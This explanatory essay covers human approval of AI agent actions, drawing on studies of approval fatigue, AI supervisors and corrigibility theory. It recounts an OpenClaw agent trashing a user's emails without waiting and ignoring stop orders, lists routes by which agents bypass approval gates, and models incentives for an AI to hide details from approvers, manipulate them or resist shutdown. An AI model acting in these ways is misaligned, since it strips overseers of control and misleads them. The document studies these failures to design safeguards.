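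Like security warnings, agents' requests for confirmation interrupt people who want to get on with something else, and most turn out not to matter. People probably get used to them too. But Wu and colleagues only hypothesize that developers review requests less closely as the number in a session grows, and they propose that later studies measure attention directly. Changing how requests look might help somewhat, but not when a developer reads every word of a command and doesn't understand it.

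People can also approve things carelessly because refusing is too much work. Half of the developers agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who found approval requests and other interruptions more demanding were slightly more likely to agree. Wu and colleagues suspect that demanding supervision causes these approvals, but the survey is equally consistent with the reverse, since developers who accept code they don't understand may later find requests about it hard to answer.

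If refusing a plan would cause problems for the user, a clearer warning may not change the decision. The storage agent could reduce those problems by offering an alternative that is ready to run, such as archiving the logs instead of deleting them.

### What an approval rate can reveal

A company that checks how often people say yes will have trouble detecting careless approval when harmful requests are rare. If an agent makes 200 requests a day and 2 are harmful, a reviewer who rejects only those 2 approves 99% of requests, which is hard to distinguish from the 100% of a reviewer who approves everything.

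| Approver | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 0 | 2 | 99% |
| Catches half the harmful requests | 0 | 1 | 99.5% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Refuses six harmless requests and misses both harmful ones | 6 | 0 | 97% |

The perfect approver says yes 99% of the time, so a high approval rate is not evidence of carelessness. The approver with the lowest rate lets through both of the harmful requests and holds up useful work. If the agent's plans improve, everyone's approval rate should rise even if they review as carefully as before.

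Automatic approval makes comparisons even harder. If an experienced developer lets routine commands run without confirmation, she sees only the less familiar requests. Her approval rate might fall even though she is no more careful than before, because harmful requests make up a larger share of what she sees.

A better test is to plant requests that the company knows are harmful and count how many the approver refuses. The software must block these requests even if she approves them. The test also needs a fair number of them, because if she catches 8 out of 10, her true rate could plausibly be from 44% to 97%, while 80 out of 100 narrows the range to 71% to 87%. The company should spread the planted requests over several months, since an approver who suddenly sees several bad requests a day will probably start looking harder.

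### Fewer requests and more time for each

Suppose the approver of those 200 daily requests has 100 minutes for them, or 30 seconds each. She catches half of the harmful ones, so one gets through every day on average.

Now suppose the agent's trigger selects only 20 requests a day for her to review, including 90% of the harmful ones. On average she sees 1.8 of the 2 harmful requests. She has five minutes for each request and catches 80% of the harmful ones she sees, or 1.44 a day. She misses 0.36, and another 0.2 run without anyone asking her, so 0.56 harmful actions a day get through. Reviewing a tenth as many requests cuts the harm by almost half.

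In general,

harmful actions that get through = h × (1 − s × c)

where h is the number of harmful actions, s is the share of them that the trigger selects, and c is the share of those that the approver catches. With h = 2, the results are:

| Harmful actions selected (s) | Approver catches 50% | Approver catches 65% | Approver catches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.10 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| 75% | 1.25 | 1.03 | 0.80 |
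| 60% | 1.40 | 1.22 | 1.04 |

Any figure above 1 is worse than asking about everything. If the trigger selects 90% of the harmful actions, she has to catch at least 56% of those for the change to be worthwhile. If she spends the extra time on email and still catches only half, the company is slightly worse off, though she has less work to do.

A trigger that selects 90% is plausible for actions that developers have listed in advance, since OpenAI's agents asked for confirmation in about 91% of the cases where they should have. The improvement in the approver's performance from 50% to 80% is an assumption. Olson and Sarter's finding about time pressure makes some improvement likely, but none of these studies compared how well the same people review 200 requests with how well they review 20.

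The company would also have trouble checking the trigger. Of the 180 actions a day that the trigger passes over, only 0.2 are harmful, or about one in 900. Someone who inspected ten of the 180 at random each day would find a harmful one about every three months. To learn about the trigger sooner, the company could also plant known harmful actions among those the trigger screens.

### Serious failures that are hard to notice

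The arithmetic counts every harmful action equally, but catching 80% of them would not help much if the other 20% included the deletion of a company's only backup. There is some evidence that people expect the worst failures to be hard to notice.

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used 163,487 Reddit posts to identify 23 ways agents disappoint their users. They asked 73 experienced users to read short scenarios and rate how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Users generally considered the more serious failures harder to notice (the correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61). Failures that were both serious and hard to notice included bypassing a security control, taking a consequential step without asking, and reporting work that the agent had not done.

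An approver can't refuse a step that the agent takes without asking, and a false report could mislead her about everything that follows. But these are opinions about written scenarios, and nobody tested whether the users would have noticed the failures. Part of the relationship may also exist because people judge a failure as more serious simply because they expect it to stay hidden.

Users' memories are a poor guide to how often things go wrong. When Mittal and colleagues first asked participants to recall a failure, only 36 of 73 described a specific one that qualified. After reading the scenarios, participants recognised many more failures. Of the 16 people who read about excessive flattery or apology, 13 had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it earlier.

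People who had experienced a failure also rated it as less serious and easier to notice than did people who had not experienced it but thought it could happen. Perhaps they had learned to spot and fix it. But anyone who suffered the failure without noticing would have said it had never happened to them, so the experienced group was bound to consist mostly of people who had noticed. For the same reason, an approver who says she always catches such failures may be leaving out the ones she missed.

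Participants rated needless requests for permission among the least serious failures, with an average severity of 1.9 out of 5. Each unnecessary question may be a small nuisance, but if approval fatigue works as researchers suspect, the main harm comes later, when the approver has stopped reading and approves a bad request.

### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer does not get bored and can read the whole record of a task before every action. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested five language models as supervisors of agents that issued refunds, handled product recalls and corrected stock records for a simulated online shop. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor saw everything the agent had done so far. It could let the action proceed or replace it with another, but it could replace only one action in each run.

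Canale and Soulis used recordings of 62 failed runs and 25 successful ones, and did not tell the supervisors which were which. When a supervisor intervened, the researchers restored the shop to its exact state before the action, carried out the replacement action, and let the original agent continue from there five times. They also let the agent continue five times from its original action. The effect of the intervention is the difference between the two success rates. If the agent succeeded four times out of five with the replacement and once out of five without it, the effect would be 60 percentage points.

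| Supervisor | Failing runs in which it intervened | Average effect on failing runs | False alarms in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | +45.5 points | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | +43.5 points | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | +35.5 points | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | +32.9 points | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | +30.6 points | 3 of 25 |

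The supervisors intervened in almost every failing run but often did not save it. Noticing that a run was in trouble seems to have been easier than finding one action that would fix it. This is encouraging for confirmation, since a reviewer that only warns a person does not need to find the fix. Canale and Soulis did not test that arrangement, though, and no people did the same task for comparison.

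False alarms would matter more in ordinary use, where failures would be rarer. Seven in ten of the recorded runs failed, far more than a company would tolerate. Suppose an agent does 100 tasks a day and one is going wrong. If a reviewer catches that one and wrongly flags 12% of the others, which was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's false alarm rate, it will flag about 13 tasks, 12 of them by mistake. A person could still check 13 tasks more carefully than 100, if she didn't get used to the alarms.

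An AI reviewer could also look for harmful actions that the trigger missed. In the example with 200 requests, suppose it checks the 180 actions that would run without approval, and flags half of the harmful ones and 5% of the rest. This adds about nine requests to the approver's 20. If she still catches 80% of the harmful actions she reviews, the number that get through falls from 0.56 to 0.48. But if the extra requests lower her catch rate below about 76%, more harmful actions get through than before.

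A model that is good at explaining failed runs may be worse at supervising live ones. Canale and Soulis told GPT-6.1 Sol that a run had failed and let it choose any step to correct. It was among the better models at this task, and its corrections had an average effect of 45.2 points, compared with 30.6 when it had to intervene during the run. As a live supervisor, it tended to step in early and make the agent read a document or an order, after which the agent could repeat its mistake. The three other models that did both jobs showed no clear difference between the two, so this may be a peculiarity of GPT-6.1 Sol. A builder should still test a reviewer on unfinished work before relying on it.

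An AI reviewer's correction can also make the outcome worse. In one of the runs that 13 models reviewed afterwards, nine replaced a faulty email to a customer, and the agent then succeeded in at least four of five continuations. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had the highest score as a live supervisor, instead changed the amount of a refund. The agent never succeeded after that change, but it succeeded in three of five continuations from its original action.

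Canale and Soulis studied honest mistakes by small models in a single simulated business, and one agent produced 41 of the 62 failures. Their results provide little evidence about a capable agent that is trying to get a harmful action past its reviewer.

The shop also had an advantage that many workplaces lack, because an AI reviewer could, in principle, find the mistake by reading all its policies and records. The head of IT, for example, refused to delete the finance logs because she remembered an audit requirement that was not in the agent's files. The company could write that rule down for the reviewer, but only after somebody realised the reviewer needed it. Some decisions also belong to a particular person, even if a machine would decide them well. A second AI's approval would not have satisfied the students who wanted to see their emails before an agent sent them.

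## Making the system wait and do only what was approved

An approver's refusal protects the finance logs only if the storage agent then leaves them alone. Builders can tell the agent to wait for approval, train the model to wait, or keep the power to delete in separate software, called the gate. A case from February 2026 illustrates how easily an instruction to wait can fail.

### The agent that lost its instruction

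Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, used an OpenClaw agent to help sort her email. For weeks she tried it on a small "toy" inbox, where it suggested what to delete and waited for her answer. Then she gave it access to her real inbox. According to the posts quoted in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, she asked for suggestions and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began moving emails to the trash without asking. She used her phone to order it to stop, but it kept going until she ran to the computer it was using and shut down its processes.

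Yue blamed compaction. A language model works from a context window, a limited amount of text that includes the conversation and everything the agent has read. When the window fills up, the software compresses the older contents and loses some details, as Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains. Yue wrote that her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, which made the agent lose her original instruction. It still had the task of cleaning up the inbox, so it carried on without the condition she had attached.

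This would explain why weeks of testing gave no warning. Suppose a window holds 200,000 tokens and the average email takes up 400. A toy inbox of 50 emails would fill only a tenth of the window, but a real inbox would fill it after 500 emails. Yue would not have seen the problem by repeating the small test.

The evidence for this cause is Yue's own account. When she asked the agent whether it remembered her telling it to wait, it apologized and said that it did and had broken the rule, which seems to contradict her account. But her question repeated the rule, so the agent could have given the same reply after losing the original instruction.

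Accounts of the damage also differ. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes a conference speaker who said the agent had deleted Yue's entire inbox. The agent reported trashing and archiving hundreds of emails, and the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* entry describes only an attempt to delete them. Email services usually let people restore trashed messages for a while, so the permanent loss may have been small.

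Yue's orders to stop failed too, although there is no sign that the agent was protecting a goal. Tom's Hardware reports that readers told Yue that OpenClaw has a hard-coded command, which is a message containing only the word "stop". Software can act on that message regardless of what the model does, but a longer message works only if the model follows it.

### An instruction, a habit or a gate

| Method | What it depends on | How a failure would show |
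|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | The instruction stays in the context window and the model follows it | Actions run without a request, perhaps after weeks of good behaviour |
| Trained habit of asking | New situations resemble those in training | A few requests are missing among many proper ones |
| Gate that holds the credentials | The agent has no other route and can't change the gate's settings | A blocked action produces an error; a bypass leaves an action with no matching approval |

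After the incident, Yue's agent wrote her rule into a memory file, which survives compaction. This addresses the cause she identified, but it still depends on the model following the rule. In a version of their security guide from after the incident, OpenClaw's developers call system prompt instructions "soft guidance only" and recommend enforcing limits through software, such as command approvals, tool restrictions, and sandboxes.

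Training puts the habit of asking into the model itself, where compaction can't remove it. But OpenAI's trained agents still failed to ask in about 9% of the cases where they should have. These failures are hard for users to notice because they look the same as actions that didn't need approval. Someone who sees the agent ask ten times a day may reasonably assume that it always asks.

A gate works even if the model has lost its instructions. The agent sends the gate a request, and the gate checks for an approval. If it finds one, it carries out the action with a password or key that the agent never holds. Yue wanted only suggestions, so she could have let the agent read her email without giving it permission to move or delete anything. Any attempt to do so after compaction would have returned an error message.

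An approval step has no effect unless it is switched on. OpenClaw runs commands on the user's computer without approval by default, which its developers call a deliberate choice for people running their own trusted assistant. But they prevent the agent from changing the main approval settings, since it could otherwise switch approvals off and continue.

An agent may also be able to get around a gate that is on. If a user lets an agent run Python code without approval, the agent can use Python to delete files. OpenClaw has a setting that requires approval for code typed directly into a command. An agent can also schedule a job that keeps running after the conversation ends, or start another session to do the work. The guide recommends denying the agent both of these tools when it handles untrusted material. Approvals for commands may not cover an email tool that connects directly to the mail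 service, so that tool could need its own gate.

A company can look for such bypasses by comparing the record of actions taken with the record of approvals. If the mail service logged 300 deletions and the approver agreed to 40, the other 260 bypassed the gate. The agent must not be able to edit either record. A capable agent might also attack the gate deliberately, so it needs the same protection as other security software.

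### Approving an exact plan

If the head of IT approves "delete the old logs", the agent can still decide afterwards which logs are old, so the approval check needs a precise record of what she agreed to.

Bernstein's *Approval cards*, the documentation of a software project, describes one way to keep such a record. Each request becomes a card that identifies the tool and its exact inputs. The card also gives the agent's stated reason, an estimate of the possible damage, an undo procedure or a warning that the action is irreversible, and an expiry time. The software then computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character of the card. The approver's decision includes this hash, so approving one version of the card can't authorise another.

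The hash shows which preview she approved, but not whether the preview was accurate. If the card's description of the damage omits the finance logs, she may approve a command she would otherwise have rejected, and the gate will enforce that approval exactly.

Approving the exact wording of a command isn't always enough either. Suppose she approves running a script named "cleanup", and the agent edits the script before running it. The same command now deletes different files. According to a copy of OpenClaw's documentation published by openskynet, the software tries to tie the approval to the script's contents, and refuses to run the script if they change. If it can't identify exactly one file for such a command, it refuses the command. The check covers only that file, so it could miss a change in a second file that the script uses.

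### How a sound approval becomes stale

On Monday the head of IT carefully reads a list of 4,000 old log files and approves deleting them on Friday. Her decision is correct when she makes it, but changes before Friday could make it wrong.

| What changes after Monday | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| The agent edits its deletion script | A hash of the script |
| Someone saves new contracts in the log folder | A list of the approved files |
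| A new program starts reading the old logs | A recorded condition that no program has used them for 90 days |
| The auditors ask for the marketing logs too | Nothing on the computer, unless someone enters the request |

An expiry time gives some protection against the last kind of change. The head of IT also needs an easy way to withdraw her approval, because she may hear from the auditors on Wednesday and remember what the agent is due to do on Friday.

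Approvals can become outdated quickly. Suppose a plan depends on ten facts, and each has a 1% chance of changing on any day, independently of the others. The chance that all ten still hold is 90% after a day, 49% after a week and 5% after 30 days.

The agent should therefore record the facts behind the plan along with the approval. It should concentrate on facts that would change the approver's decision, because if it recorded the entire state of the computer, every trivial change would stop the work and send her another request. Most of these facts ought to be in the preview already. The agent may not recognise some of them as important, so she should be able to add her own conditions, such as "only if the backup finished last night".

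The gate has to check these conditions immediately before acting. If it checks all 4,000 files at 9:00 and takes until 9:20 to delete them, someone could update a file at 9:10 and lose the update. The gate can avoid this by locking the folder, or by checking and deleting each file in a single operation.

When a check fails, the agent should stop and ask again, showing only what has changed. A request like "3 new files since Monday, 4,000 unchanged" takes much less effort to review than a second copy of the full list. If the agent changes the plan, it should ask again even when it considers the change an improvement, because otherwise it would be deciding which changes matter to her.

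### Working in stages and undoing them

Huang and Zhou recommend dividing a plan into subtasks that the agent can each compensate for if something goes wrong later. They take the idea from the Saga pattern, a method for handling long transactions across several computer systems. The storage plan might have these stages:

1. Move closed projects to the archive. The agent can move them back, although this takes up to twelve hours.
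2. Switch off the nightly job that reads the old logs. The agent can switch it on again.
3. Delete the logs. The agent can't undo this.

If the second stage breaks the billing report, the agent switches the job back on and then, if necessary, returns the projects. The deletion comes last because the agent can reverse everything before it. Each stage should leave the company in an acceptable state, since the approver might refuse the next stage or not answer for a week.

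The head of IT could approve the first two stages together, on the condition that the agent stops if the bill falls by less than 15% or any program reports an error. This saves her a request, and the condition gives the agent a definite result to compare with its forecast. She would still approve the deletion separately.

An undo can also become stale. Suppose an employee gets a project back from the archive and edits it. If the agent then "undoes" the move by restoring the original folder, it could overwrite the employee's work. Some undos repair only part of the harm, as when a second email corrects one that people have already read. The agent could test the undo by restoring a few archived files before moving the rest, so that a failure would affect only those few.

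Limits on speed and scope, such as the sandboxes and budget caps that Huang and Zhou recommend, help when neither the approval nor the undo works. If Yue's agent had been limited to ten deletions a minute and she had needed five minutes to reach her computer, it could have trashed at most 50 emails before she shut it down.

### Why a system might try to influence the decision

All of these failures can happen even if the system has no reason to avoid a refusal. A system that pursues a goal may have such a reason, because it can usually achieve more of the goal if nobody stops it.

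Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. It at least tolerates people altering it or shutting it down, and does not deceive or manipulate them. It repairs or reports broken safety measures, and any new systems it builds are corrigible too. Soares and colleagues study the simplest form of correction, a shutdown button. Refusing a system's request for approval raises much the same problem on a smaller scale, since the refusal stops a plan that the system's goal favours.

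In their model, an agent acts, people either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. One utility function, a rule that scores outcomes, applies if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, another applies that rewards the agent for shutting down. Their results depend on the size of that reward.

Suppose a plan is worth 10 to an agent if it goes ahead, and a refusal is worth c. With an honest preview, the chance of refusal is 40%. Hiding a detail lowers that chance to 10% but makes the plan worth 1 less.

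honest preview = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4c = 6 + 0.4c

hidden detail = 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c = 8.1 + 0.1c

If c is below 7, the agent does better by hiding the detail. If c is high enough, the agent has the opposite incentive, to provoke a refusal. Suppose an alarming preview also carries a penalty of 1 and raises the chance of refusal to 70%. It is then worth 2.7 + 0.7c, which is more than an honest preview is worth when c is above 11. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent with too large a reward for shutting down might deliberately cause harm to make people press the shutdown button.

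When c is between 7 and 11, honesty is the agent's best option. As manipulation gets easier, this range narrows towards 10, the value of the plan. An agent skilled at manipulation would therefore be safe only if its builders set c almost perfectly and kept adjusting it as the agent's prospects changed.

Builders could instead subtract points for deception. Soares and colleagues consider this unsatisfactory because the agent would still have an incentive to influence people in any way that the builders' definition of deception doesn't cover. They compare it to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They would rather build a system that has no such incentive.

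### Making the agent indifferent to a refusal

Stuart Armstrong, one of the authors of *Corrigibility*, devised a method known as utility indifference, which adjusts c automatically. In the version the paper analyses, the agent receives this correction if people press the button:

f(a) = E[N | not pressed, a] − E[S | pressed, a]

Here a is the agent's first action, N is its ordinary utility and S is its utility for shutting down. The correction makes the agent's expected utility the same whether or not somebody presses the button, so the agent won't give up even a little utility to change the chance of a press.

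Unfortunately, the agent won't make even a small effort to keep the button working either. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes software for construction machines. It would not go to any trouble to make the machines stop when people press the button, because the correction compensates it for whatever goes wrong after a press. Similarly, a storage agent that wrote a deletion script would have no reason to make the script respect a refusal.

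The method also has a stranger flaw. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. The agent could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. It scores its actions as if nobody will press the button, which, with the arm in place, means assuming the coin lands heads. The agent therefore values building the arm at 10, though the arm has no effect on the coin. An agent like this could take wild gambles and arrange for people to stop it whenever it loses.

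Soares and colleagues found no utility function that met all their requirements. They suggest that a different way of reasoning about cause and effect might fix the problem with the coin, but they consider the problem with the construction machines harder.

### Why uncertainty may not preserve deference

The Off-Switch Game describes a robot that asks before acting because its estimate of the action's value may be wrong and the person's answer is useful information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this robot with the indifferent agent because it allows for the possibility of error in its estimate.

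Soares and colleagues had already objected to relying on uncertainty. They imagine programmers who tell a system to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and who expect to correct it by complaining if it does something alarming. The system is uncertain what satisfies people, so it studies whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would still resist people who tried to switch it off to stop it from drugging everyone. The programmers' mistake was in the instructions for learning what to do, and the system isn't uncertain about those instructions.

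*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) models this objection as a small game. In CIRL, the framework behind the Off-Switch Game, an AI learns what a person wants while working for her. The AI in Carey's game chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows which value the risky action has, and she advises the AI. In 10% of cases, a programming error reverses a sign, so the AI calculates the bad result as +54 instead of −50.

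An AI with this error always chooses the risky action, because both 2 and 54 are better than 1. The human could tell it which of the two to expect, but neither answer would change its choice. It therefore causes a loss of 50 in 5% of games, which lowers the average by 2.5. Even if every other game scored the maximum of 2, the average would be 0.95 × 2 − 2.5 = −0.6.

Carey then adds ways to shut the AI down.

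| Version of the game | Result |
|---|---|
| The AI treats a shutdown order as advice | The faulty AI ignores it, and the average stays negative |
| Software forces the AI to obey the order | The human can get an average of 0.9 |
| Software forces obedience, but the AI can take a route where nobody can give the order | The faulty AI takes that route, and the average is negative again |
| The AI also gets a large reward for shutting down | Even a working AI shuts down, so the average is 0 |

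In the second version, the human orders the safe action. A working AI obeys and earns 1. A faulty one starts the risky action, so the human shuts it down and the result is 0. She doesn't need to know in advance which kind she has.

Compensating the AI for the reward it would lose by shutting down also fails if another option is even slightly better for it, such as using the button's hardware for something else.

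Carey argues that safety should depend on one small module that engineers can verify, instead of on the system having correct beliefs about everything that could matter. A gate is such a module. Its main weakness is that an agent may have a second route to the files, which the third version of the game models fairly well.

Yudkowsky calls a closely related difficulty the problem of fully updated deference, which is also the title of an Arbital entry cited in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024). An uncertain system defers to a person because it expects to learn something from her. The more it learns, the less her next answer can add, and once it expects to learn nothing more, it no longer has this reason to wait. That may do little harm if it has learned the right values. But if its builders gave it the wrong way to learn them, it will become confident in the wrong values and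 treat her objection as her mistake.

In the logs example, deleting them gains $10,000 if nobody needs them and loses $30,000 if somebody does, so it is worthwhile if the risk that somebody needs them is below 25%. If the agent assumes that the head of IT gives the wrong answer 1% of the time and estimates the risk at 1% before asking, her refusal raises its estimate to 50%, and it has good reason to obey. If it starts at 0.1%, her refusal raises the estimate only to about 9%. The agent would then conclude that she is probably wrong and that it should delete the logs anyway.

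The system could easily reach 0.1% after reading years of records in which no program used the old logs, if it failed to account for auditors who might need them. More such records would only increase its confidence.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could reply that a system with accurate beliefs should sometimes overrule a person who makes mistakes. Their theorem is sound, and the disagreement is about whether builders can count on its assumptions. Carey answers that a shutdown button exists for cases where the other safeguards have failed, so the button shouldn't rely on them.

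Christiano questions whether a system needs to wait for a person so often. In the discussion below Arbital's entry on task-directed AI, he imagines taking a genie that safely consults people and replacing most of the consultations with predictions of their answers, though it would still occasionally ask a real person. He argues that this version could cause a catastrophe only if it predicted an answer wrongly or if the original genie would have caused one too. He also expects constant consultation to become impractical. Yudkowsky's worry about approval still applies, because people might approve a fatal plan by mistake, and the system could correctly predict that approval. Accepting predicted approvals would also make the predictor part of the gate, and engineers would find it much harder to verify than a password check.

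### Giving the system a different goal

Soares and colleagues noticed a tension between two of their requirements. They wanted the agent to pursue its ordinary goal until somebody pressed the button, but also to try to keep the button working. The AI researcher Max Harms proposes making corrigibility the system's only goal. The system would then carry out commands as part of serving the people in charge, and if they refused to approve an action, their refusal would not frustrate any competing goal, because the system would have none.

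Much therefore depends on the definition of corrigibility. If the definition covered the approver's ability to click "refuse" but not her understanding, a system might preserve that ability while choosing what she learns beforehand. Perhaps people could fix a small error of this kind, because the system would still accept most corrections. But they would have to notice it first, which is harder when the error affects what the system tells them.

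In contrast, Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. Such a system has no reason to disable its off switch. If it gained a dangerous ability that let it shut itself down, it would presumably do so, which would alert its developers. The obvious danger is that it could manipulate people into shutting it down, as in the example with the large c. Goldstein and Robinson argue that their proposal can overcome this problem. But even if it can, a system that wants to be shut down need not want people to make an informed decision about its plan, so the proposal seems less useful for confirmation than for emergencies.

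Other researchers have extended the Off-Switch Game to players with different information. In that setting, an agent can have a reason not to wait for confirmation even when its goals exactly match the approver's. For example, if it detects that a disk is about to fail and can't explain this to the approver in time, asking could lead to a refusal that works against their shared goals.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) looks for utility functions that would make an agent corrigible in this setting. The agent can disable the off switch and act, wait for the human, or shut itself down. The human gets a choice only if the agent waits. The paper counts the switch as working only if an agent that waited and was then told to stop would actually turn off. It shows that a small set of utility functions is enough to guarantee corrigibility in a single round of an adapted version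 of the game, and then extends the approach to many steps.

This result is more encouraging than the one in 2015, but it applies only to an agent that maximises those functions. Developers train a language model with rewards and then test how it behaves, rather than writing utility functions into it, so they could reward exactly the right things and still get a model that has learned something slightly different. That would be the kind of error in a system's goals that Carey warned about, and the developers would still want a gate that works without the model's cooperation.

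## Whether a genie that asks first still differs from a sovereign

A gate can make a storage agent wait for approval both when it is carrying out a command and when it is pursuing a standing mandate. This fits Bostrom's claim that a preview does not clearly separate genies from sovereigns. The claim is part of a longer argument that the two differ less than they seem to, because each could imitate the other.

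### The imitation argument

Bostrom's argument (pp. 148–150) runs roughly as follows:

1. A good genie obeys the intention behind a command, so it needs a detailed understanding of what its user wants. Bostrom compares it to a "super-butler".
2. Builders could give a sovereign the goal of obeying the commands people would have given if they had built a genie. A superintelligent sovereign would guess those commands well, and it could ask when it needed to, so it would behave like a genie.
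3. A superintelligent genie could likewise predict its next command. Bostrom asks what anyone gains by making it wait for the command.
4. The stop button is not a reliable difference, since a genie that has failed malignantly ignores it.
5. If builders can give a genie a preview, they can give a sovereign one too.

He concludes that the kinds do not differ in what they could ultimately do, only in which safety precautions suit them.

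Bostrom extends the argument to oracles. A genie acts as an oracle if people only command it to answer questions. An oracle can stand in for a genie by giving step-by-step instructions, or even by writing a genie's source code. He still treats the oracle as a separate kind because people can keep it in a box. Bostrom therefore accepts that two systems that can imitate each other may differ a good deal in safety.

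His question about what waiting adds is easy to answer for today's agents, because the person's answer can differ from the one the agent would predict. The audit requirement wasn't in the storage agent's files, so if the agent had predicted the head of IT's answer about the finance logs, it would have wrongly expected a yes. A superintelligence might have guessed that auditors would want the logs, so waiting would add less. But people want a preview mainly in case the system guesses wrong.

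### What a preview leaves open

Bostrom's last step is valid: if both genies and sovereigns can offer a preview, the preview by itself does not distinguish them. But a preview can give people far more control over one system than over another, and adding one can change a system so much that its old label no longer fits. Four questions help identify when that has happened: who starts an action, how long the mandate lasts, whether the system needs actual or only predicted approval, and whether a person can still refuse later.

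A sovereign might have a standing mandate to keep a company's computing costs down but need the head of IT's approval for every change. It might propose archiving closed projects on Monday and cancelling unused software licences on Tuesday. If she stops answering, it does nothing. A genie would behave almost the same way if she told it every morning to find one saving and ask before making it. The main difference is that the sovereign chooses what to work on, so it may never raise the problem she cares about most.

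Suppose a user gives a genie a single command, "keep our computing costs as low as possible for the next ten years", and approves its preview of the forecast results. If the genie then makes 1,000 changes a day, that one approval covers 3.65 million changes. Most of them will depend on software and staff that the user's company doesn't have yet, so no preview could describe them in any detail. The genie will pause for its next command, as Bostrom's definition requires, but only after it has decided for itself what to do for ten years.

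| System | Who starts an action | Length of mandate | Approval | Chance to refuse later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie with one small command | The person | Until the task is done | Actual, once per command | Before the next command |
| Genie with a ten-year command | The person, once | Ten years | Actual, once | Only if it obeys an order to stop |
| Sovereign that asks before every act | The system | No fixed end | Actual, for every act | Before every act |
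| Sovereign that imitates a genie | The system | No fixed end | Mostly predicted | Only if it obeys an order to stop |

A sovereign that asks for approval before every act leaves people with much more control than a genie carrying out a ten-year command. To judge either system, an evaluator needs to know how much it can do after a single approval and whether withdrawing that approval would stop it.

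Other definitions separate genies from sovereigns differently. The ten-year command would not count as a task under Arbital's stricter definition of a genie, because further effort could always lower costs a little more. *Strategic AGI typology* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes an "autonomous AGI", roughly Bostrom's sovereign, as an AI intended "to neither require nor accept further direction". A system that waits for approval before every act requires direction, so under this definition a preview of that kind would separate genies from sovereigns.

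### Acting on predicted approval

In 2014 Christiano proposed an agent that always relies on predicted approval. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* explains it with an agent called Arthur and a human called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh doesn't have to say anything, although asking him is one of the actions Arthur can consider.

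In an essay on Arbital, Christiano later grouped this design with two similar ones under the name "act-based agents". One of the others does what its user would tell it to do, and the other does what its user would prefer. All three act on the user's short-term preferences. A chess player, for example, may prefer to castle now, to keep a bishop, to win the game, or to gain respect by winning. An act-based agent would act on preferences near the start of that list, though Christiano says he isn't sure where to draw the line.

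Act-based agents resemble Bostrom's genie in some ways. In the comments on Arbital's entry on task-directed AI, Christiano writes that every act-based agent is a genie if a genie is a system that relies on people to find short-term strategies with good long-term results. Yudkowsky replies that a genie's users choose the short-term goals themselves, while an act-based agent has to predict which goals its users would approve.

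An act-based agent also starts its own actions, has an open-ended mandate and needs only to predict that people would approve. This makes it very similar to the sovereign Bostrom describes, which obeys the commands people would have given. It can therefore look like a genie because it serves short-term preferences, and like a sovereign because it doesn't wait for commands.

With predicted approval, Arthur tries to predict what Hugh would think after long consideration. If he predicts this well, he could avoid some of the false approvals that a real Hugh would give when tired or in a hurry.

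Judging plans by a person's current approval may also reduce an AI's incentive to manipulate that person. Steven Byrnes explains how in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026), building on work by Abram Demski. An agent that wants a high rating tomorrow from a person named Hugh could get one by brainwashing him tonight. An agent that judges each plan by what Hugh would currently think of it should reject the brainwashing, because he would object to it.

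Byrnes sees something similar in human pride. Suppose Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty, and wants Hugh to think well of him. Alex could trick Hugh into believing that he is honest, but the idea puts him off because he imagines what Hugh would think of the trick. Byrnes takes this as evidence that an intelligent being can have such a motive, but he does not claim to know how to build a safe AI from it. The method also doesn't correct Hugh's ordinary mistakes, so an agent that searches for the highest predicted rating could still choose a harmful plan that Hugh would overrate.

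### When the prediction differs from the person

Yes-or-no approval is a poor target for prediction because it doesn't reflect how much is at stake. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing. He believes that Hugh knows whether the bridge is sound, and that Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0. Crossing then has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so Arthur drives across.

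Finer ratings can fix this. If Hugh gave a needless wait 0.995, because it wastes only a few minutes, and kept 0 for driving onto a bridge that collapses, the expected ratings would be

crossing = 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

waiting = 0.99 × 0.995 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.995

and Arthur would wait. A storage agent that deletes a file whenever it is 99% sure of a yes has the same fault as the first version of Arthur. It would treat a temporary file and the company's only backup alike.

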